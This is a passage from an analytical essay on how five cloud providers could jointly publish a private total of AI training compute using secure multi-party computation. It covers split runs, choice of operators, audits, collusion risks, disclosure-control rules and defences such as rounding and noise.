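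*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The total wouldn't identify any customer, so the providers could tolerate more errors, as long as the error rate stayed about the same from quarter to quarter. Otherwise, a change in the classifier's error rate could be mistaken for a change in the industry's AI compute.

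It is easier to ask the customer how its hours divide between training and inference. A developer has little reason to lie if the total won't identify it, but it may not want to tell its provider. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have their own AI labs, so the developer would be describing its research effort to a competitor. It could instead send its figures directly to the operators as shares, but the scheme would then have many more contributors, and the provider couldn't vouch for the numbers.

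Training and inference are also getting harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, which makes much of training look like inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as the two converge. The providers would have to decide whether reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and abandoned runs count, and keep to that decision for years.

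They could avoid the problem by counting every job above the threshold, whatever its purpose. An auditor could check this from the bills alone. But the total would then mix research with ordinary use of finished models, and governments mostly want to know about the research.

### Runs that cross clouds

Developers commonly rent from several companies. Anthropic, for instance, added SpaceX and CoreWeave to its existing suppliers in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the five providers' entries came from these runs:

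| Run | Hours, millions | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | A |
| 2 | 32 | 17 at A and 15 at B |
| 3 | 10 | B |
| 4 | 20 | C |
| 5 | 10 | D |
| 6 | 5 | E |
| 7 | 6 | 3 at C and 3 at D |

The total counts run 2 correctly, because A enters its 17 million hours and B enters its 15 million. But if the providers also counted runs, A and B would each count run 2.

Run 7 as a whole is above the threshold, but each half is below it, so neither C nor D enters anything for it. The total is 100 million when it should be 106 million. The count of seven runs is correct only because counting run 2 twice offsets missing run 7.

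With five providers and a threshold of 4 million hours, a run can be missed this way only if it is smaller than 20 million hours, assuming that each provider combines a customer's accounts. *Governing Through the Cloud* makes a similar argument for legal thresholds. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep the next model below the threshold at each one. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten companies can host such training.

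The five providers could therefore lower the threshold to 1 million hours. Both halves of run 7 would then count, and no run of 5 million hours or more could drop out of the total entirely. The total would also include many smaller runs, so it would reflect large-scale training in general better but frontier work less well.

### Whose hours are they?

Cloud companies rent compute from each other, so two of them can count the same hours. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some of its compute from "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and rents it out to its own customers. If provider D ran its 10-million-hour job on chips rented from C, and C had included those hours in its 20 million, the true total would be 90 million.

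The provider that bills the company doing the training should probably count the hours. C would leave out the chips it rented to D, because it doesn't know what D's customer did with them. If the chips' owner counted the hours instead, the entries would be easier to compare with chip purchases, but C would have to ask D about D's customers. C and D already know about their contract, so they can settle who counts those hours without telling the other three providers.

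This rule leaves out hours that a developer rents directly from a neocloud outside the group. It also leaves out developers that train mostly on their own chips, such as Meta or, before SpaceX acquired it, xAI. Such a developer could contribute without being a cloud provider, but it would be one more company to persuade.

Leaving out a provider's own AI lab would create a bigger gap. If run 1 belonged to provider A's research division and A counted only outside customers, the total would fall from 100 million to 77 million. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a company shouldn't be able to escape a rule by calling its use internal. Each provider should likewise count its own lab as a customer. Even then, the providers should publish the result as a total for five companies, because nobody knows how much large-scale training happens elsewhere.

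### Matching runs without naming them

Someone has to match jobs across clouds to count the runs correctly, or to recover run 7 without lowering the threshold for everyone. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could report large jobs to each other or to a regulator under customer identifiers instead of names. This would hide very little, because only a few developers can pay for a run like number 2, and its size alone might identify the developer. Scrambling the names with a public formula doesn't help either, since a rival could scramble the names of the twenty best-known AI developers and look for matches.

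OpenMined's *What is PyVertical?* explains private set intersection, a cryptographic tool that lets two parties find the items on both their lists and learn nothing else about each other's list. But if A and B used it, each would learn that run 2 also used the other's cloud. B could use this in its next negotiation with that customer. *Delegated multi-party private set intersections from extendable output functions* describes a version for several parties, which finds the items that every party holds. With five providers it would find nothing, because no run used all five clouds.

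The providers need a protocol that groups jobs by run and reveals only the final figures. Each provider could enter every job above 1 million hours as a hidden run number and a hidden number of hours, then add blank lines to bring its list to 20 and hide how many such jobs it has. The operators compare each line with every line from the other four providers, which takes 4,000 comparisons, without learning which ones match. They add up the hours for each run, discard runs below 4 million hours, and publish the total of 106 million hours in seven runs. The operators would have to multiply hidden numbers as well as add them, which requires a more complicated protocol than the one in the table of shares.

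Rival technology companies already do something similar for advertising. Advertisers want to know how many different people saw a campaign across several platforms. *The Halo Cross-Media Measurement Framework* (2023) describes a system whose developers include Google, Amazon, Meta and TikTok. Each platform labels its viewers using a shared statistical model, so that different platforms should usually give the same person the same label. Each platform then compresses and encrypts its list of labels, and several independently run servers use MPC to count the distinct labels across all the lists. The servers also add random noise, which barely affects a count of millions of viewers but would make a count of seven runs useless.

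For compute, the weak point is that the shared label has to come from the developer. Only the developer knows that the jobs at C and D belong to the same run, and a developer that wanted to keep the run out of the total wouldn't give both providers the same run number. The providers could match jobs by customer instead, but this would merge separate runs by the same developer.

Matching by customer would also let a malicious provider test whether a developer has a large job with another provider. It could enter an invented job of 5 million hours for a developer that isn't its customer. The published number of customers would go up by one if no other provider had a large job from that developer, and would stay the same if one did, because the developer would already be counted. The malicious provider would need a good idea of what the number would have been without the invented job, but with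 only a handful of large customers to count, it might well have one.

Private matching is probably not worth the trouble in a first version. The providers can compute total chip-hours without it, and the lower threshold deals with most of the split runs.

### Choosing the operators

The public would see a regulator as a credible operator, and the regulator would learn nothing from a single share. But it might have the legal power to demand the other two shares, which some providers would fear. It doesn't need to be an operator, because it gets the total when everyone else does.

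A university suited the Boston project because it had no use for the payroll data. A university's independence from cloud providers is less certain, because they fund a lot of computer science research. *CryptDough* (2026), for example, presents new MPC software and thanks the Boston Women's Workforce Council for a real use case and Amazon for a research award. Amazon's rivals would want to know about such an award, though it is no reason to suspect anyone.

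An accounting firm is used to handling confidential figures and could lose a lot of business if it leaked them. But it may already work for one of the five providers and want to work for the others.

The providers could also do everything themselves, as in the three-bank proposal. Each would split its figure into five shares, keep one and send one to each of the others. They would not have to trust anyone outside the group, and if a provider guarded its own share, the other four could not directly decrypt its figure even if they colluded. But any of the five could ruin the total by publishing a false sum, and outsiders would have to trust a number that the industry had produced about itself. Halo's rules allow companies that supply data to run some of the servers, but require more than two servers and at least one run by someone who does not supply data.

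A university, an accounting firm and a nonprofit such as ISRG, which already runs a server for Firefox, would probably be the best choices to run the three servers. Provider E only has to believe that one of them is honest. Each organization should install and manage its own server, since the Estonian system lost much of its protection because one administrator set up all three. Each should also sign a contract with penalties for sharing the data it receives.

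### Where to put the servers

Operators often rent their servers from cloud companies. System builders often require each server to be in a different company's cloud, such as one at Amazon and one at Microsoft, so that no one company can combine the shares, according to *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025).

Here, following that advice would mean renting servers from the contributors themselves. If the university rented from Amazon, the accounting firm from Microsoft and the nonprofit from Google, each of the three companies could see one share of every entry. One share reveals nothing by itself, but the three companies could combine theirs to recover the figures of the two smaller providers, even if the operators were honest.

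The operators don't need a cloud for this computation. Renting makes sense for heavy MPC, in which servers exchange huge amounts of data. Liu and colleagues propose speeding up such work by putting the parties' machines close together but under separate control. Adding five numbers is much lighter work. The Danish auction handled about 9 million numbers on three laptops, so three laptops would be more than enough here. Each operator could buy its own laptop, keep it in a locked room and connect it only during the computation.

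The operators would still have to be careful with the services connected to the laptop. Many universities and accounting firms use Microsoft or Google for email and backups, so an automatic backup could copy a share to a contributor's data center without anyone noticing.

### Checking that the figures are true

So far, provider A could have entered 30 million instead of 40 million and passed every test. The compute thresholds in existing laws have the same weakness because they rely entirely on developers' own reports, as *flop around and find out llm training workload size* points out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying compute workloads as an unsolved problem. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the incentive to report falsely is especially strong where a provider and an AI developer are the same company or close partners, as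 is true of much of the industry.

One approach is to use a hardware meter that signs its readings, which proves where they came from and that nobody changed them afterwards. The chips already report their own power use and activity, but software can fake or replay those reports. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) instead measured the electricity flowing into a single Nvidia H200, and could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. An outsider can take this measurement without relying on the operator's software.

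Doing this for a building is much harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) notes that a data center rarely runs one job at a time, so a single electricity meter records the combined power use of a large run and many smaller ones. A meter on every chip would avoid this but cost far more than a quarterly statistic is worth. Chips that measure and certify their own workloads might eventually be cheaper, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes FlexHEG, a framework for building such checks into chips, as still at an early design stage. Signed readings also can't reveal chips that have no meter.

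Random audits look more practical. Suppose provider A had 400 million H100-equivalent hours of capacity in the quarter. It divides them into about 17,000 blocks, each covering the equivalent of 1,000 H100s for a day, and records how much of each block went to large training runs. It publishes a commitment to each block's record, so it can't change the records later. With suitable commitments, A can also prove that the hidden amounts add up to the figure it entered. After the commitments are published, an auditor picks blocks at random and asks A to reveal those records and show the supporting bills and logs.

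If A has hidden 10 million hours of training, 2.5% of the blocks are false, and a check of 100 random blocks has a 92% chance of hitting at least one. If A has hidden only 1 million hours, the chance falls to about 22%, but a lie that small changes the total by only 1%. The blocks have to cover all of A's chips, including the idle ones. A list of training runs wouldn't work, because the auditor can't pick a run that A left off the list. The auditor also needs an independent list of the chips, or A could leave out a whole building.

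These audits reveal some of the information that the cryptography protects. An auditor who finds that about 10 of the 100 blocks went to training can estimate A's figure at 40 million hours, give or take 12 million. It would make sense for each provider to use a different auditor, so that no firm could estimate the figures for the whole market. But there are only four very large accounting firms, so at least one of the five providers would have to use a smaller one.

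Chip sales and electricity use offer a cheaper but much rougher check. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending gave 1.64 million, with a wider interval. Converting power to compute also depends on which chips a company has, because Amazon's Trainium2 delivers about a quarter less compute per megawatt than the mix of Nvidia and Google chips in Epoch AI's model. Sales figures are imprecise because chips can take weeks or months to go into operation after delivery.

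An outsider's estimate could therefore be off by a quarter even if it used an honest company's own power figure. These are also estimates of capacity, which only puts an upper limit on training. They could rule out A having used 800 million hours for training, which is twice its capacity, but they couldn't show whether it used 30 million or 40 million. Their best use is to check that the audit's list of chips is about the right length.

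Legal penalties deter lying only if they are large and somebody can discover the lie. Rahman gives the maximum penalty under California's SB 53, which applies to AI developers, as $1 million. The 10 million H100-hours that A left out would have brought in $20 million at about $2 per hour, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024. A $1 million fine with a 92% chance of detection probably wouldn't deter A if it had a serious reason to lie. A might worry more about losing access to the result or having to admit publicly that it had falsified its figures.

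The most sensible approach combines commitments, random audits and a contract with substantial penalties. Signed readings could replace some of the paperwork if the hardware improves. All of this takes more resources than computing the sum itself.

### What the sum would cost

To make its shares, each provider generates two random numbers and does two subtractions. Each of the three operators then does four additions, and combining their results takes two more, for a total of 24 additions and subtractions. At a generous 16 bytes per share, the 15 shares take up 240 bytes. Liu and colleagues put the processor time for a basic MPC step at nanoseconds to microseconds, and additions require no communication between the operators. The arithmetic would therefore take well under a thousandth of a second and cost a tiny fraction of a cent.

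The range proofs and encrypted connections take longer, but still only seconds. Even private matching would be manageable. Comparing two 128-bit run numbers takes about 127 multiplications, so 4,000 comparisons would take about half a million multiplications. At a microsecond each, that is roughly half a second of processor time, plus network delays. Current MPC software can do far more, and *CryptDough*, for example, runs database queries and AI models on hidden data.

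Reaching agreement would cost a great deal more. The five providers and three operators would need 28 separate contracts if each pair signed one, so a single contract for all eight would be better. Before signing it, they would have to settle the threshold, the conversion rates between chips, the treatment of reinforcement learning, the rule for rented chips, the audits, the penalties, the release date and who pays. Lawyers would have to attend most of these discussions because the participants are competitors. If each organisation spent 500 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, which may well be too low, the negotiations would cost $800,000 in total.

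Halo's history suggests that it would also take years. Its developers published a technical plan in 2020 and tested a first version of the MPC protocol in 2021. *The Halo Cross-Media Measurement Framework* explains that each country using the free software still has to work out governance, funding, contracts and audits. Green (2025) reports in *Next steps for Halo and cross-media measurement in 2026* that the British system was running by December 2025 and covered more than 60% of the country's advertising market by spending. The American system had only just begun trials. The project had developed antitrust training for its contributors but had not yet had its first full technology audit.

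A compute total could be quicker than Halo because it is only a sum of five numbers. But Halo has customers who badly want the result. A backer of the American system told Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing* that it could save the industry up to $50 billion over three years by reducing wasted advertising. The cloud providers wouldn't save nearly as much by publishing a compute total, so a government that wanted one would probably have to pay for it and might have to require the providers to take part.

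## What colluding providers or operators could learn

Colluding operators could pool their shares and recover every entry from the five providers. Colluding providers could subtract their own figures from the published total to learn what the remaining providers contributed in total. This exposes less, but no protocol can prevent it, because it requires only the published total and figures the colluders already have.

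### Operators who pool their shares

Provider A's figure of 40 million hours was split into three shares, 512, 877 and 651, and each operator received one. Two operators who compare their shares learn nothing, but all three together can recover A's figure and the other four entries.

The threshold the designers set determines how many operators must collude, but also how many must take part to open the result. If any k of n operators can open it, then n − k + 1 absent operators can block it, as Gong, Kate and colleagues point out in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*.

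| Operators | Colluders who can recover every entry | Absentees who can block the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns add up to one more than the number of operators, so any gain in secrecy reduces reliability by the same amount. Adding operators can improve both, but the providers would need two more organisations that they all trust. For a quarterly statistic, three out of three still seems right, because the providers can re-enter their figures but can't make a leaked figure secret again.

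The providers probably wouldn't notice a leak. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, note that someone who has split a secret can't tell whether the parties holding the shares have secretly rebuilt it, let alone prove it.

### Providers who pool their figures

Once the total of 100 million is revealed, provider A can subtract its own 40 million and learn that the other four entered 60 million. If A works with B, which entered 25 million, they learn that C, D and E entered 35 million. Any four providers working together can learn the fifth's exact figure.

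Statistical offices have the same problem with collusion in business surveys. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for official statisticians, calls a coalition of three companies against a fourth "rather theoretical", but suggests that a financial adviser who works for all three is a more likely equivalent.

A cloud provider's customers could play the adviser's part. In the example, C's entire entry of 20 million hours comes from one training run, so the developer behind that run knows C's figure, though it may not know that C had no other large jobs. If the developer mentions the size of the run while negotiating with A, A can subtract another 20 million hours without C's agreement.

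### What public estimates add

Colluding providers can use good public estimates of other providers' compute in place of exact figures, which lets them narrow down a remaining provider's total to a range. Suppose A and B have worked out that C, D and E total 35 million, and public estimates put D between 8 and 12 million and E between 4 and 6 million. D and E together then have between 12 and 18 million, so C must have between 17 and 23 million.

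How much A and B gain depends on what they knew before. If outsiders could already place C between 16 and 24, the answer is hardly news. The largest provider has more to fear. Suppose public estimates of every provider are good to within 20%, so that everyone already places A between 32 and 48 million:

| Who pools figures | What is left of the total | Resulting range for A |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 32 to 48, as before |
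| B alone | 75 | 33 to 47 |
| B and C | 55 | 37 to 43 |
| B, C and D | 45 | 39 to 41 |
| B, C, D and E | 40 | 40 |

A small provider is safer because the errors in estimates of its larger rivals are large compared with its own figure. If A and B tried to work out E's figure this way, they would get a range from −1 to 11 million, which is worse than the public estimate they started with.

A 20% margin of error is realistic for installed capacity. Epoch AI puts the combined capacity of Google's TPU chips between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, about 18% either side of the midpoint. Outsiders therefore already know roughly how much capacity providers have, but they know much less about how the chips are used. If the estimates for D and E were as uncertain as Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute, A and B could narrow C's figure only to between about 12 and 26 million hours.

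These ranges aren't guarantees, since Epoch AI expects the true value to fall outside some of its intervals. But estimates improve and published totals remain available, so someone with better data in 2028 could use the 2026 totals to infer individual providers' compute.

### When statisticians refuse to publish

Statistical offices use fixed rules to decide whether a total is safe to publish. The simplest requires a minimum number of contributors, usually three. sdcTools explains that an office worried about coalitions could raise the minimum, but wouldn't know how far. If 99 of 100 companies publish their accounts, anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total to find the last company's figure, yet nobody would want to suppress every total with 100 contributors.

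Other rules are based on how unequal the contributions are. A limit on the largest firm's share may not stop the second-largest from closely estimating the largest's figure. In sdcTools' example, the total is 100,000 and the two largest firms have 50,000 and 49,000. The largest has only half the total, but the second can subtract its own figure and conclude that its rival has at most 51,000, which is 2% too high. These two firms would also meet the 70% limit in the Agri Stats settlement.

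The p% rule deals with this case by subtracting the two largest contributions from the total and requiring the remainder to be at least p% of the largest contribution. For the five providers the remainder is 35 million, or 87.5% of A's 40 million, so the total passes easily. If B and C might collude, the rule also subtracts C's 20 million, which leaves 15 million, or 37.5%. If D might collude with them, only 5 million is left, or 12.5%, and the total would fail if p were 15.

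A dominance rule instead limits the combined share of the largest few contributors. According to *Producing Safe Tables*, a manual for disclosure-control software, it is not uncommon to suppress a total if the top three contributors make up more than 70% of it. A, B and C together make up 85%, so a statistical office using this rule would suppress the compute total.

The p% rule is too lenient here because it assumes that B knows nothing about C, D and E except that their figures aren't negative. The dominance rule is probably too strict for an industry where five companies own most of the capacity, since it would prohibit almost any total. The providers will have to decide for themselves how precisely a rival may know their figures.

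### Testing a total before anyone sees it

A statistical office can look at the figures before it decides whether to publish a total, but nobody can see them in an MPC system. The operators therefore have to run the test on hidden numbers and reveal the total only if it passes.

*Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs* (Veugen, Spini and Muller, 2025) presents a system that enforces the minimum-number rule. Organisations use it to count how often they have seen signs of a cyberattack, and it reveals the sum only if enough of them enter a non-zero number. Each organisation enters its number as binary digits. The system subtracts each digit from one and multiplies the results, which gives 1 if every digit is zero and 0 otherwise. It can then count the non-zero entries without learning whose they are. With 20 contributors, it can handle three sums a second. It assumes that most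 participants are honest, and it can't stop someone with nothing to report from entering 1.

A dominance test for the compute total would also need comparisons. To check that no provider has more than half the total, the operators would double each hidden entry, compare it with the hidden total, and multiply the five yes-or-no answers together. If they opened only that product, they would learn only whether all five had passed. The three-largest rule would take ten comparisons, one for each possible trio, and the p% rule would take twenty. All of these tests need far fewer comparisons than the 4,000 that private matching would take.

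The test also reveals information. sdcTools says it is "absolutely essential" to keep the parameters of a dominance or p% rule secret, but the providers have to agree on the test before they enter any data. If they all know that the limit is one half, B can infer from a published total of 100 that A has at most 50. By subtraction alone, B could infer only that A has at most 75.

A refusal to publish can reveal more. Suppose A's hours doubled to 80 million while the others stayed the same. A would then have 57% of the new total of 140 million, so the operators would withhold the total. Everyone would know that one provider had more than all the others combined, and could easily guess which. B could add its own 25 million to the lowest estimates for C, D and E and conclude that A had more than 53 million. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) accordingly treats suppression as a possible output, to be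 assessed like any other. The operators could reduce the leak by withholding the total without giving a reason, since a missing entry or a late correction would also stop publication.

B could also get around the test by lying, and only the fear of an audit would stop it. If B entered 70 million instead of 25 million, the total would be 185 million and A's share only 43%, so the operators would publish the total. B would then subtract its false 70 million and learn that the others had 115 million, which the test was meant to hide.

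### Making the total less revealing

Suppose five smaller cloud companies joined, each with 2 million hours that outsiders could place only between 1 and 3 million. B and C together could then narrow A's hours only to between 32 and 48 million, which the public already knew. These firms would protect A's figure much better while adding only 10% to the total. But five more companies would have to sign the contract and pass audits, and the protection would work only if they stayed out of the coalition.

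Rounding is a simpler defense. If the operators published the total to the nearest 10 million, all four of A's rivals together could only narrow A's figure to between 35 and 45 million. The operators would have to round the total while it was still hidden, or they would see the exact total themselves. The published total could be off by up to 5 million, and a slow rise would show no change for several quarters and then a sudden jump.

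The operators could also add random noise to the total, but none of them should know its value. If each added its own random number, two colluding operators could subtract theirs and leave only the third's. They could instead generate 100 hidden coin tosses. For each toss, every operator secretly flips a coin, and the hidden result is heads if an odd number of the three coins land heads, so one honest operator is enough to make the result fair. The operators count the heads while keeping the count hidden, subtract 50, and add that many million hours to the total before revealing it.

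This noise would put the total off by about 4 million on average. The four rivals' estimate of A's figure would be within 5 million of the truth about 70% of the time. This protection is far weaker than differential privacy, but the rivals would learn little beyond what they could get from public estimates. Repeated results would weaken it further. If A's figure stayed the same for a year, the rivals could halve their typical error by averaging four quarterly results.

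I would start with rounding, since it needs no new contributors and anyone can understand it. If the providers also published breakdowns, rounding might not be enough, because rivals could combine the totals using linear programming, as Magrefty did with SCRAM's totals.

### Paying operators to report each other

None of these measures protects the entries from the operators. A contract can penalize operators for pooling shares only if someone finds out, and the person most likely to find out is another operator.

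Gong and colleagues use this to reward whoever first proves that it knows the secret and fine the others. Suppose each of three operators deposits $5 million and a buyer offers each of them $3 million for its shares. The first to report keeps the bribe, recovers its deposit and receives, say, $2 million more. The other two keep their bribes but lose their deposits, so each ends up $2 million worse off. An operator that doubts it would report first should therefore refuse the bribe.

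The scheme needs at least two colluders who care about money. With three operators, it would therefore tolerate one malicious operator if recovering the entries takes all three shares, but none if it takes two. In the two-share version, an innocent third operator could also lose its deposit, because the recovered secret is the same whichever pair rebuilt it.

Dziembowski and colleagues instead build the evidence into the shares, so that rebuilding the secret gives at least one colluder a proof against another. Their scheme also prevents a dishonest provider from helping one operator frame another. It assumes that colluders can't quickly compute a huge number of hashes (outputs of a standard scrambling function) inside their own MPC protocol. Gong and colleagues object that colluders may find other ways to cooperate without showing each other their shares.

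Colluders can also threaten each other with penalties for reporting. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no whistleblowing scheme is unconditionally secure against colluders who can bind one another to pay such penalties. Its own protocol requires only a small deposit, and it still protects against these groups when the deposits backing their pact are larger than that by a factor of roughly the threshold, which would be three here. Rewards don't help if one hacker or spy agency controls all three servers, because it has no partner to betray it.

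Much of this work is aimed at blockchains, where the operators may be anonymous. A university, an accounting firm and a nonprofit are known parties, so an ordinary contract with deposits and a reward for reporting collusion would probably work as well.

### Catching operators who break the protocol

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) describes parties who are willing to cheat, but only if they can avoid being caught. Aumann and Lindell think this description fits many businesses. A protocol has covert security if it has at least a known probability, such as 50% or 90%, of catching any attempt to cheat. This probability is called the deterrence factor.

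The usual method is to do the work several times and check most of it. The operators could prepare ten batches of hidden coin tosses, open nine at random, and use the tenth. An operator that rigged one batch would escape detection only if that batch was the one left unopened. Opening the other nine is safe because they contain no provider's data. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, add signed records that let an honest party prove the cheating to outsiders.

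A 90% chance of detection still leaves a 10% chance that cheating succeeds, and Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) warn that the honest party may then lose all its privacy. Newer versions make the checks more efficient but rely on other assumptions. *Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* requires an honest majority, which would mean two of the three operators. *Honorific Security* leaves the checking to an outside arbiter and is up to 13 times as fast as protocols with full malicious security, but it is designed for two parties.

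Speed hardly matters for a quarterly sum of five numbers, so the operators might as well use full malicious security, which detects almost every deviation from the protocol. Neither this nor a weaker kind of security helps against operators who follow the protocol and then tell each other their shares.

### Shares that identify the leaker

Traceable secret sharing addresses a different threat, in which an operator sells its share. The seller might hide the share in a program, called a reconstruction box, that outputs the secret when the buyer supplies the missing shares. An investigator who obtains the box can test it with false shares.

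The Danish auction's line, for example, hid the number 12 in three shares, 49, 86 and 22, any two of which were enough to recover it. Suppose a box contains either operator 1's share or operator 3's. Given operator 2's true share of 86, the box outputs 12 in either case. Given 87 instead, it outputs 11 if it contains operator 1's share and 15 if it contains operator 3's, because the line pivots around the share inside the box. Real schemes also give each operator its own secret so that a dishonest investigator can't frame an operator.

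*Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a seller could defeat this by making the box destroy itself after one use. It instead ties each share to its holder's identity, on the assumption that a buyer will want proof that a share is genuine before paying. This approach requires a majority of the parties to be honest. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that sellers could easily build boxes that escape all the earlier schemes, and presents stronger schemes.

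The newest schemes still depend on how the box behaves. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) traces leaks without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard, but it also proves an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier questions. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single investigator with a threshold of the share-holders. If the threshold were all three operators, tracing would require the leaker's cooperation.

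Tracing also works only while the sellers have too few shares to recover the secret themselves. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) excludes larger coalitions because they can leak the secret itself, which leaves nothing useful to trace. If all three operators colluded, they would sell the secret as a list of five numbers. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, do trace coalitions that reach the threshold, but their colluders sell a means of decrypting messages. Their method could suit a system like SCRAM, in which the firms hold shares of a key, but it wouldn't help trace a list of numbers.

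### Governments that demand the shares

If all three operators are in the United States, a court or agency could order each of them to hand over its shares, without having to bribe anyone, and might forbid them to tell the providers.

The simplest defence is for the operators to delete their shares as soon as they have published the total. A government could not then obtain those shares with a later order, but it could order the operators in advance to keep the next quarter's shares.

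The providers could also choose operators in different countries. In their work on fast networks for MPC, Liu and colleagues note that servers placed close together may come under the same political authority, which matters if the parties don't trust each other's governments. Adding five numbers doesn't need a fast network, so the operators could be on different continents. A government could then recover the entries only by getting the shares from all three operators. A multinational accounting firm would be a poor choice of operator, because a government might pressure the firm's local office even if its server was in another country.

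Placing the operators in different countries also has drawbacks. A provider would find it harder to enforce a contract against a foreign operator, which was one of the Boston team's reasons for rejecting a system with three operators abroad. Any of the three governments could also prevent the total from being computed by ordering the operator in its country not to take part.

Foreign operators can't protect a provider from its own government, which can demand the provider's records directly. A government could also use such orders to learn the figure of a company outside its jurisdiction. If A, B, C and D were American and E were European, the United States could order the four American companies to report their figures. Subtracting those from the published total would give E's exact figure, 5 million hours.
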